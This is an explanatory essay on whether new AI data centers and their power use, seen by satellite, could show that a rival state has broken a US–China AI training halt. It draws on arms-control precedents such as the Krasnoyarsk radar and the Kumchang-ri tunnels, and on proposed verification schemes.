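# Data-Center Construction and Electricity Use as Signs That a Rival Has Broken an AI Training Halt

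## What a training halt would forbid and what data centers show from outside

A training halt is an agreement between rival states, or a pair of matching pledges, to stop training AI models above a stated amount of computation. The states are usually assumed to be the United States and China. No such halt is in force as of December 2026. Under a halt, each government would want to check whether the other was complying, and data centers would be the largest things it could watch from orbit. Data centers are the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models, along with their cooling machinery and power lines. People who study such agreements disagree about how strongly a new data center on the rival's territory would suggest a violation.

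Each side would want proof that the other had stopped, because a state that halts while its rival trains in secret falls behind in a technology with commercial and military uses, and it may not find out until the rival's new model is already in use. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of the leading AI companies in July 2026, says that countries as well as companies face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 1,224 signatories wanted the tools for a future slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one.

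How much a government gains by secretly breaking the halt depends on how soon its rival finds out. If the rival discovers the training run early, it can resume its own work, so the cheater gains only a short head start and loses the agreement. With late discovery, the cheater keeps its whole lead, which may grow by itself. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a question-and-answer piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes researchers who increasingly find that their models help them build better models faster. A government that is complying also needs to be able to prove it, because a rival that wrongly suspects a breach may leave the agreement.

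Inspectors inside the buildings could learn the most, but they would also be exposed to trade secrets and perhaps military work, and no agreement yet lets them in. A state can observe from outside without permission, using its own satellites and other intelligence tools, which arms-control specialists call national technical means. Singer describes the science of verifying limits on AI as "nascent" and thinks it is unclear what is technically possible.

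### Where the diplomacy stands

The nearest thing to a halt so far came on September 12, 2026, when the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted embedded evaluators, meaning independent outsiders with access to a lab's internal models, logs and communications. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Amodei sought an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Leicht pointed out that the industry had yet to agree whether a "paced" lab is one that keeps its models below some level of ability, limits its computation, or shifts resources from new models to existing ones. President Donald Trump had shown no interest, and China's foreign ministry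 dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing might change its mind once Chinese companies saw more evidence of danger in their own models.

At a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, though Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. White House science director Michael Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling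 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, adds that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a limit on training. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

### Training, inference and the units of both

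The AI models at issue are very large sets of stored numbers. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by setting those numbers. The computers run text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust each number slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations, according to an estimate in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity.

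Each of those operations is a FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations a second and would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. A halt would most naturally set its limit as a total number of FLOP. That total measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, so a slow cluster can break the same limit as a fast one if it runs long enough.

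Inference is the use of a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. It does not change the model's stored numbers. Epoch AI estimates that a leading model produces about 100 words a second, so a 1,000-word reply takes around ten seconds. One reply takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service produces replies day and night, and together they can occupy a great many machines.

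Training and inference both run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Because newer chips are much faster, analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4.

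IT power is the most that a site's computing equipment can draw, and facility power is the most that the whole site can draw, including cooling and electrical losses. One of Nvidia's standard racks, a metal cabinet holding 72 GPUs, draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10. Crusoe, which is developing the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, plans 1.2 gigawatts of facility power there. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the overhead factor, or PUE. If it were 1.2 at a 1.2-gigawatt site, the computing equipment could draw one gigawatt. An analyst who mistakes one measure for the other will overstate or understate the rival's computing power by the overhead factor.

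### The parts of a large AI data center

The core of the site is one or more halls filled with rows of racks. Each rack stands a little over two meters tall on about half a square meter of floor. Engineers pack the chips closely so that they can exchange data quickly, but this makes removing heat the site's biggest engineering problem. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity that goes into a rack comes out as heat. A rack drawing a hundred kilowatts gives off as much heat as more than sixty household fan heaters at full power. Chips that cannot shed this heat overheat and perform worse.

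Large fans and air conditioners can cool a conventional data center, but air carries off too little heat for the dense racks in AI data centers, so these use liquid. Coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then leaves the rack and passes its heat to water, which carries the heat out of the hall. Operators usually release the heat outdoors in one of two ways. A water-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its coils and loses far less water. Operators could also discharge the hot water into a river, but this harms wildlife, and American law regulates it.

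Both common cooling methods put bulky machinery outdoors, because the heat has to reach the atmosphere and wall vents cannot release enough of it at these densities. In satellite images of Abilene, the cooling units appear as dark rows beside pale buildings, and Epoch AI concludes that a building with many giant chillers beside it is probably a data center. Monitoring from outside relies on this equipment being visible. Estimating how much computing power a row of chillers serves is harder and introduces its own errors.

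The electrical equipment is nearly as conspicuous. A site that takes power from the grid needs a substation, a fenced yard of transformers that lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. Many developers also build their own power plants, most often gas turbines, because gas is fairly cheap and the plants go up quickly. Epoch AI describes Abilene as using both, with on-site turbines first and a grid connection to follow. Data centers also have backup generators, typically diesel. Plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 of them. Backup generators give some indication of a site's size but almost none of its activity, since they stand idle most of the time. US air-pollution rules help keep them idle, because generators at gigawatt scale could use up a year's emissions allowance within a few hours.

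A site like this is hard to build unnoticed. According to Epoch AI, the Abilene site covers 875 acres, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, costs $32 billion and takes about two years to build. Construction can be faster, though. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after being told it would take two years.

### Building, running and training

Discussions of "AI data centers" as evidence tend to conflate three acts. The first is building a facility, which means clearing the land, putting up the halls, installing the chillers and the substation, and filling the racks. The second is running it, which means switching on the chips to compute something, such as chatbot replies, weather forecasts or a company's accounts. The third is training a forbidden model there, which means running a particular kind of program on enough chips for long enough to exceed the halt's limit.

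Neither construction nor heavy electricity use proves that a state is breaking the halt. A developer may finish a hall and leave it unused because it lacks chips or a grid connection. An operator may run a site at full capacity for years to serve customers without training a model above the limit. A state may also break the halt in a data center it finished before the halt began, so there would be no construction to notice.

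Epoch AI estimates the planned capacity of the Abilene data center at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, more than 250 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4. At that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about three days. Real runs don't reach their chips' full theoretical speed, but at a third of it the run would still take only about nine days. A site that took two years to build could therefore complete a forbidden run in under two weeks and spend the rest of the year on legitimate work. Satellites are well suited to observing the construction, but the run is much harder to pick out. Even in the United States, where companies announce their projects and reporters visit them, Epoch AI says that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using a finished data center.

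A halt on training forbids only training, unless its text says more. The text might also ban new sites above a certain size, or require each government to declare its large facilities, so that an undeclared site would be a breach whatever went on inside it. Without such a clause, a government does not violate the halt by building a data center, however suspicious the building looks to its rival. Matching pledges make this problem worse than a treaty does, because a pledge may be only a few sentences in a communiqué, which each side interprets in its own way. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how the November understanding on military AI will work. If a halt were announced in that style, each government would have to decide for itself, probably during a dispute, whether new chillers at a site in the other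 country were a violation.

There are three views on whether building a large new AI data center during a halt is a breach. On the strictest view, it is, because by the time a forbidden training run begins it may be too late to respond. On a more moderate view, construction is a reason to inspect. The builder must explain the project and provide some way to check the explanation, and only what the inspectors find can count as a breach. On the third view, construction doesn't count at all, because ordinary computing needs the same buildings, and a rival should be judged by its chips and what they are used for.

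## The case for treating new construction as a breach

Governments can use satellites to observe a rival's data centers, but not the training that a halt forbids. Supporters of treating new construction as a breach would therefore write limits on data centers into the agreement, so that it also forbids something both governments can see.

Large data centers suit such a rule because they are easy to photograph, stay where they are and take a long time to finish. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington group known for counting other countries' nuclear weapons, puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. It also found that satellite images work better for following construction than for following activity afterwards. Once a site is running, an outside observer cannot see the training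 itself and may see just vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there.

If a halt limits only training, a photograph of a new gigawatt site in a rival's territory supports a suspicion but does not prove a breach. If the halt also limits data-center construction, the rival is in breach when the walls go up. A government can then publish the photograph, demand that work stop, and respond to a refusal before the computers are installed. It does not have to prove why the rival is building, which is the question the two sides would be least likely to agree on.

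Arms control negotiators have often restricted what they could monitor and accepted that some of what worried them would not be covered. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in the commentary to a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count more easily than the missiles themselves. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests because the parties could not reliably detect them.

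### Facility limits in the proposals

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) review ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, from satellites to chips that report their own misuse. They consider two kinds of violation, unauthorized training runs (for example, runs above a FLOP limit or without a license) and unauthorized data centers. They suggest that an agreement could restrict the form, size, quantity and location of large computing facilities, and the parties would then need to detect the construction of an offending site as well as its operation. They also mention caps on a site's total computing capacity and on how fast its chips can exchange data.

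Satellites can find large buildings and the heat they give off. Wasil and colleagues think that detecting training runs, even with inspectors inside a data center, would probably take chips that keep activity logs, which an agreement would have to require. A government with no access to its rival's sites therefore has a fair chance of enforcing a limit on buildings but very little chance of enforcing a limit on training alone. Some of the suggested limits are easier to check than others. Photographs show the size, number and location of buildings, but computing capacity has to be inferred, with wide errors, and networking is not visible.

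MIRI's draft is the most detailed text of a halt agreement so far. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if they first reported them, handed over the code and data for review, and got written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that existed before the agreement, the draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, because many people already have copies and could otherwise keep improving them.

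The draft would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government had declared and that the other parties could monitor. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives their figures for larger clusters, assuming that chips run at half their peak speed. The third column shows how long a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take at the same speeds.

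| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Use of satellite images to a foreign government, per Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | somewhat useful, not reliable |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | none listed |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | none listed |

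A limit on buildings helps a great deal if the halt's FLOP limit is near the size of the largest recent runs, because satellites can find every cluster big enough to break that limit within a year and a half. With a limit as low as MIRI's, a cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in 12 days, and satellites might miss it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a government would have to watch clusters a tenth the size after about two years. This is part of why they want to ban much AI research.

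MIRI's draft limits chips and does not ban new data centers. The articles in its Appendix A let governments keep large sites where they are, leave them in private hands, and expand them. The commentary expects some building, since moving scattered chips into monitored facilities may take more space than those facilities have. A government could build an empty data hall without breaking any article, but it would be in breach if it installed more than 16 H100-equivalents there without declaring the site. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so if it were complying, the other parties would know before any chips arrived.

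Some clauses come close to limiting facilities. A government may not scatter its chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. The Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, could cap yearly chip production so that neither country stockpiles chips for a sudden exit from the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered going further by ending chip production or destroying existing chips, but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss. They chose not to ban construction even though they are among the people most frightened of advanced AI.

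### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A Soviet radar is the best precedent for a building that broke a treaty before anyone used it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles. A nationwide defense needs very large radars that take years to build, so the negotiators restricted radars as well as interceptor missiles. Under Article VI, each country could put new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", where they could warn of an attack but would be poorly placed to guide a defense of the interior.

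In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet land. The radar was years from working, but Article VI of the ABM Treaty restricted where such a radar could stand and which way it could face, and the photographs showed both. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later it called the radar a violation without qualification.

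Soviet diplomats replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose that the treaty's agreed statements exempted from its limits on large radars. American officials answered that it looked just like a known Soviet early-warning radar at Pechora. From then on the two governments argued about the radar's purpose, and no photograph could settle that question to Moscow's satisfaction. Moscow let American congressmen tour the unfinished site in September 1987, suspended work that autumn, and agreed in September 1989 to tear the radar down. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

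This supports the strict view. Article VI made the large radar in Washington's pictures a violation that it could show to allies and to Congress. Without the article, Washington would have had no grounds for complaint. The radar never entered service. The quarrel lasted six years largely because of the exemption for space tracking. A halt that banned new data centers "except for inference" would invite the same quarrel, since a data hall built for inference looks much like one built for training.

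The case also gives supporters of a construction ban two reasons for caution. First, a government that kept building while its diplomats talked could have a working data center long before a six-year dispute like this one ended, so an agreement would need to stop the work soon after a complaint. MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but it does not order a pause in the meantime. Second, even if the rule on construction were clear, each government would have to guess why the other had broken it. Later Soviet accounts say the site was chosen because building in the Arctic would have cost more. If they are right, the Americans found a real breach but read too much into it.

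### The turbines in Memphis

A smaller and shorter dispute took place in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs its Colossus data center. According to FAS, xAI had permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site. In the spring of 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

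The people who complained only had to compare the number of turbines in a photograph with the number in a permit. They did not need to know what the turbines powered or which model xAI was training. Neither side could dispute the count for long, and xAI ended up within the number it had started with. Satellite analysts could make the same kind of comparison under a halt that allowed each country a fixed number of large sites.

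The xAI comparison still makes the strict view look stronger than it is. xAI has to answer to local regulators and American courts, but a rival state does not. Nobody could charter a plane over a Chinese data center, although FAS thinks a satellite could have counted the Memphis turbines too. Turbines are also easier to classify than buildings. FAS lists the stages of a data center's construction in order, from site clearing and foundations through steel, roofing and cladding to cooling units and substations. Those last two are much of what distinguishes a data hall from a warehouse. If the agreement counts a breach from the foundations, the monitoring state gets the longest warning but will sometimes mistake a warehouse for a data center. Counting a breach only once the cooling units appear would reduce those mistakes but leave less time to respond.

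Satellite images can show when a builder misreports its progress. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, reported that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete, but images from that month showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. A state breaking a halt would understate its progress rather than exaggerate it, but the same kind of images would expose that too.

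### American proposals to stop building

American politicians are already debating a domestic ban on data-center construction, mostly for reasons unrelated to China. The most developed proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders with a House companion by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt work on new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones as soon as it became law. The pause would end only when Congress had passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release, protecting workers, and keeping data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

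The bill is partly about AI risk. Its findings quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes humanity out, and the required review would have to ensure that AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity". When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), referred instead to "long-term economic and social stability".

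The pause would begin and end regardless of what other countries do. That is odd because the bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. The bill's only means of influencing other countries is a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to those without comparable laws. China would be among them, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report that Sanders's office reposted. If the bill passed, the United States would freeze its own construction and get no promise from Beijing in return. Chinese analysts could confirm the freeze from satellite images and from the quarterly public reports that the bill requires on each site's energy use and heat output.

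Most of the other support comes from anger over electricity prices. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), counted more than 100 local moratoriums on data centers by March. On November 11, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a national one. A spokesperson said Hawley wanted it to last until Congress guaranteed that rates would not rise, according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Six days later, a group of House Democrats and members-elect urged passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Representative Jim McGovern of Massachusetts accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", but Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices and pollution, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a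 national moratorium* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so the bill may do better in the new year, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What a freeze would cost

A ban on new data centers can't limit training without also limiting everything else that data centers do. The same buildings serve chatbot users, run companies' cloud software and store hospital records. Demand for these services would keep growing under a halt, because people could still use existing models and find new uses for them. A government could well accept a limit on training, which affects a few companies, but refuse a limit on construction because it would affect most of the economy.

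The White House accord of September 29, 2026, suggests that the present American government would do that if it accepted a halt. Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and other executives agreed with Trump on voluntary safety standards. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to keep their tools from breaking into other people's computers. That same day Trump repeated his support for rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Asked whether this might cost Republicans votes in November, he said the companies would make communities "happy" about the construction. The accord does not limit training, so it does not show what Washington would trade for a Chinese promise. It does show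 that Trump will discuss safety with the AI companies but still does not want them to stop building.

A freeze would also do nothing about the sites already built. Operators could raise an existing site's capacity by replacing its chips, with little change visible from above. The Sanders bill would forbid such upgrades, but that ban would be hard to enforce by satellite. And a freeze would preserve the gap in computing power between the two countries at signing, which the country behind has little reason to accept.

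Defenders of a construction rule can answer much of this by narrowing it, for example to sites above a certain size. The Sanders bill uses size in its definition of an AI data center, which covers any site that is used to develop or run AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its chips with liquid. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a 20-megawatt site could power at most about 28,000 of them, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are counted. At the speeds in the table above, 28,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit in about ten hours but would need more than six months for a run the size of Grok 4's. Newer chips do more work per watt and would shorten both times. A size limit could therefore support a halt with a high FLOP limit, as long as the parties lowered the size limit as chips improved, but it would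 do little for a halt as strict as MIRI's. It would restrict inference less than training, because a company can spread its users over many smaller sites.

The other way is to forbid only undeclared sites. Each country would register its large data centers, including those under construction, and could build as many as it liked. A large data center missing from the register would be a breach as soon as the other side found it, whatever its purpose. This applies MIRI's rule for chips to buildings, so a hidden site would be a violation before any hardware arrived. The rule would be a small burden on an honest government, which would only have to register its sites. It also keeps the advantage that Article VI gave Washington in 1983, since the accuser need not show what the building is for. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000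 H100-equivalents, so the rule would have some force against large sites even without inspectors.

The version of the strict view that permits registered construction seems the most likely to survive a negotiation, and it also restricts builders the least. A country could register a dozen large data centers, finish them on schedule in full view of its rival's satellites, and carry out a forbidden run in any of them without breaking the rule on construction. The other government would know from the register where to look, but it would still need people or instruments inside to learn what the chips were doing.

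## The case for treating new construction as a reason to inspect

Under the middle position, a government may ask about a large new site on its rival's territory and send inspectors if the answers leave doubts. The rival is in breach only if the inspectors find something forbidden or it refuses to cooperate.

The best argument for treating new construction as a reason to inspect is that an honest government and a cheating one would build the same data center, so any fixed response to it will be wrong about one of them. A rival that treats the construction as a breach may punish a country for running ordinary cloud services. Ignoring it would lose the rival its longest warning, because a large site takes far longer to build than a forbidden training run takes to complete. Asking about the site does little harm in either case. An honest builder has good reason to answer, because a rival that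 stays suspicious may leave the halt. A cheating builder has to lie and keep the lie consistent with its chip deliveries and with what visitors see on the floor.

### From a photograph to a finding

Suppose an American satellite photographs two long halls under construction in northern China, with a new substation and space for several hundred chillers. The halt does not restrict construction, so nothing in the picture is a breach, but Washington asks Beijing what the site is.

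Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put such a request at the bottom of a ladder of responses to ambiguous evidence. They quote a 1985 arms-control study, according to which a standing commission of experts that meets to clear up misunderstandings is perhaps the most important form of cooperation between treaty parties. The ABM Treaty had such a commission, but it did not settle the dispute over Krasnoyarsk.

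Beijing then makes a declaration about the site. A useful declaration names the operator and the customers, and gives the planned power, the type and number of chips, and the date they will arrive. A description such as "commercial cloud services" would fit many data centers and give inspectors nothing to check. Inspectors then visit and compare the site with the declaration. If the two match, Washington can drop the matter until the site changes.

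If doubts remain after the visit, Baker and colleagues propose that the suspicious side escalate. It could start a focused investigation, with more interviews and more frequent sampling of chips. It could ask for access that is normally off limits, such as permission for its own people to read the developer's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the rival switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, which would be very expensive. It could also impose part of a penalty, so that a government cannot escape punishment for a major violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones.

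Baker and colleagues would not rely on this sequence alone to verify a halt. Their main design has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. The paper lists satellite images and inspections of suspect sites among 15 supplements, because each is too narrow or too easy for a determined government to get around.

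Baker and colleagues still think the supplements are worth having, partly because a government that evades one may expose itself to another. A government could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and the company's employees might talk. Satellites can also pick out suspect sites for inspectors to check. But the technical layers were far from ready in 2025, and Baker and colleagues expected that governments could circumvent them until researchers made substantial progress. If two governments signed a halt soon, they would have to rely more heavily on inspectors and informants than the six-layer design suggests.

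### How nuclear inspectors use images and drawings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, already combines satellite images with inspections. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) reports that analysts routinely use the images to check whether what a state has told the agency is accurate and complete, watch known sites for changes, look for undeclared activity, and help plan inspections. They also turn the images into site plans of buildings and structures, so inspectors can arrive knowing which buildings are new. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it uses images of the Yongbyon nuclear complex to keep a detailed monitoring plan up to date in case they return.

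The agency uses the images to complement other information because they are rarely conclusive. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an announcement for a research seminar, says the visual signs of weapons work are so subtle, varied and deliberately disguised that no automatic method can tell whether a site is making weapons. It adds that commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day, and one analyst can review about 100 of them. A list of declared sites at least gives analysts a place to start.

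Baker and colleagues would also borrow the nuclear practice of design information verification. A state gives the IAEA the design of a new plant, and inspectors check the building against it, including during construction, for rooms or pipes that the drawings leave out. In a data center, inspectors would look for a hidden room that could hold an undeclared cluster.

An agreement would have to say when the builder must hand over the drawings, and the IAEA's experience suggests that the timing matters a good deal. The agency's original rule required a state to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. In 1992 the agency began asking for the design as soon as a state decided to build. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. In September 2009 it disclosed a half-built enrichment plant inside a mountain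 near Qom, days before Western leaders revealed that they knew about it. Iran said it had disclosed the plant earlier than the old rule required, but the agency answered that a state could not drop the new rule on its own. If a data center takes two years to build, a rule like the old one would let the builder keep the drawings from its rival for about the first 18 months.

Early visits would also be the easiest for a government to accept. An unfinished hall contains no models or customer data, so there is little for a foreign inspector to steal. Inspectors could measure the rooms, the electrical supply and the cooling, and keep the results as a baseline for later visits. But they would learn almost nothing about how the owner will use the hall once the chips arrive.

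### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States had this problem in North Korea in 1999. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. Building new graphite-moderated reactors, the type it had used to make plutonium, would have violated the deal.

The United States became suspicious of an underground site at Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, and the military crew that built Yongbyon was also working on the site. Some analysts judged from the excavated soil that there was room for a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, and they thought the dams and pipeline were its cooling system. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, a South Korean opposition lawmaker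 said in October 1998 that North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. Quinones, who had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea, was more doubtful in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He knew from his own visits that the country put all sorts of things underground, and he wanted Washington to demand an inspection before drawing any conclusions.

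An American delegation pressed for access during 12 hours of talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 but left without an acceptable offer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korean officials said that the tunnels were for storing food and that the Americans could look inside for $300 million. The two governments reached an agreement on March 16, 1999.

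Fourteen Americans inspected the site from May 20 to 22. According to the State Department's account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and videotaped all the underground areas, crossed them several times at their own pace, and saw no attempt to hide any part. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the Agreed Framework. Its experts found the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly laid out for extracting plutonium, but thought North Korea could adapt them "with substantial modifications". A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

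The visit resolved the specific accusation and helped the Clinton administration meet Congress's conditions for funding the Agreed Framework. How much it cost is harder to say. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that North Korea dropped its demand for cash and got a pilot potato-growing project. The day before the team arrived, Washington announced 400,000 tons of food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI describes the food as a substitute for the cash and values the 600,000 tons that North Korea received at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first requested. But the United States had also sent 500,000 tons in 1998, before any deal, so it might have sent much of this food anyway.

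The inspection left several questions open. Skeptics pointed to satellite evidence of extra vehicles and people at the site beforehand, and suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out. The State Department's spokesman replied that the digging had not reached the stage at which anyone would bring in such equipment. The department never publicly established what the tunnels were for. A defector later connected them to a uranium mill under another mountain, though his account reached South Korea only through a Chinese report of his questioning. Because the Americans could not rule out that North Korea would convert the site later, they had bargained for the right to return every year. The inspection also gave them no information about other sites. The Agreed Framework collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret uranium program unrelated to Kumchang-ri's empty tunnels.

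Yearly visits would be less effective at keeping a data center under control. North Korea would have needed years to fit a reactor into the mountain, but an operator can fill a finished hall with racks in weeks. Inspectors could leave an empty hall in May and return the next May to find it full of chips that had already done a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor the entrances between visits, using the fences and cameras that data centers already have, so that no chips could come or go unnoticed. It estimates that governments could do this within two years. The precedent is the 1991 START treaty, which let each side post monitors at the gates of certain missile plants on the other's territory.

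### Inside the data hall

Once the chips are installed, inspectors can open a rack, read the chip model, and count the chips, while an analyst working from satellite images has to guess at them from the size of the cooling system. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how American officials could inspect chips sold abroad. The company sends a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers in advance, and the inspectors check a random sample of devices against it. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly, and would save it for risky cases. A video tour is cheaper, but the host could fake the footage with AI. They also point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there, which is one more reason for a detailed declaration.

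An inspector can also check the cables. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so it needs fast links across the hall. Chips that only answer users can work in much smaller groups. Finally, an inspector can read the logs AI companies keep of the jobs they run. If the logs were accurate, a job that occupied most of a site for nine days would be hard to miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read these logs, the code and staff messages but not to change anything. However, the host writes the logs, so Wasil and colleagues thought inspectors would probably need chips that keep their own.

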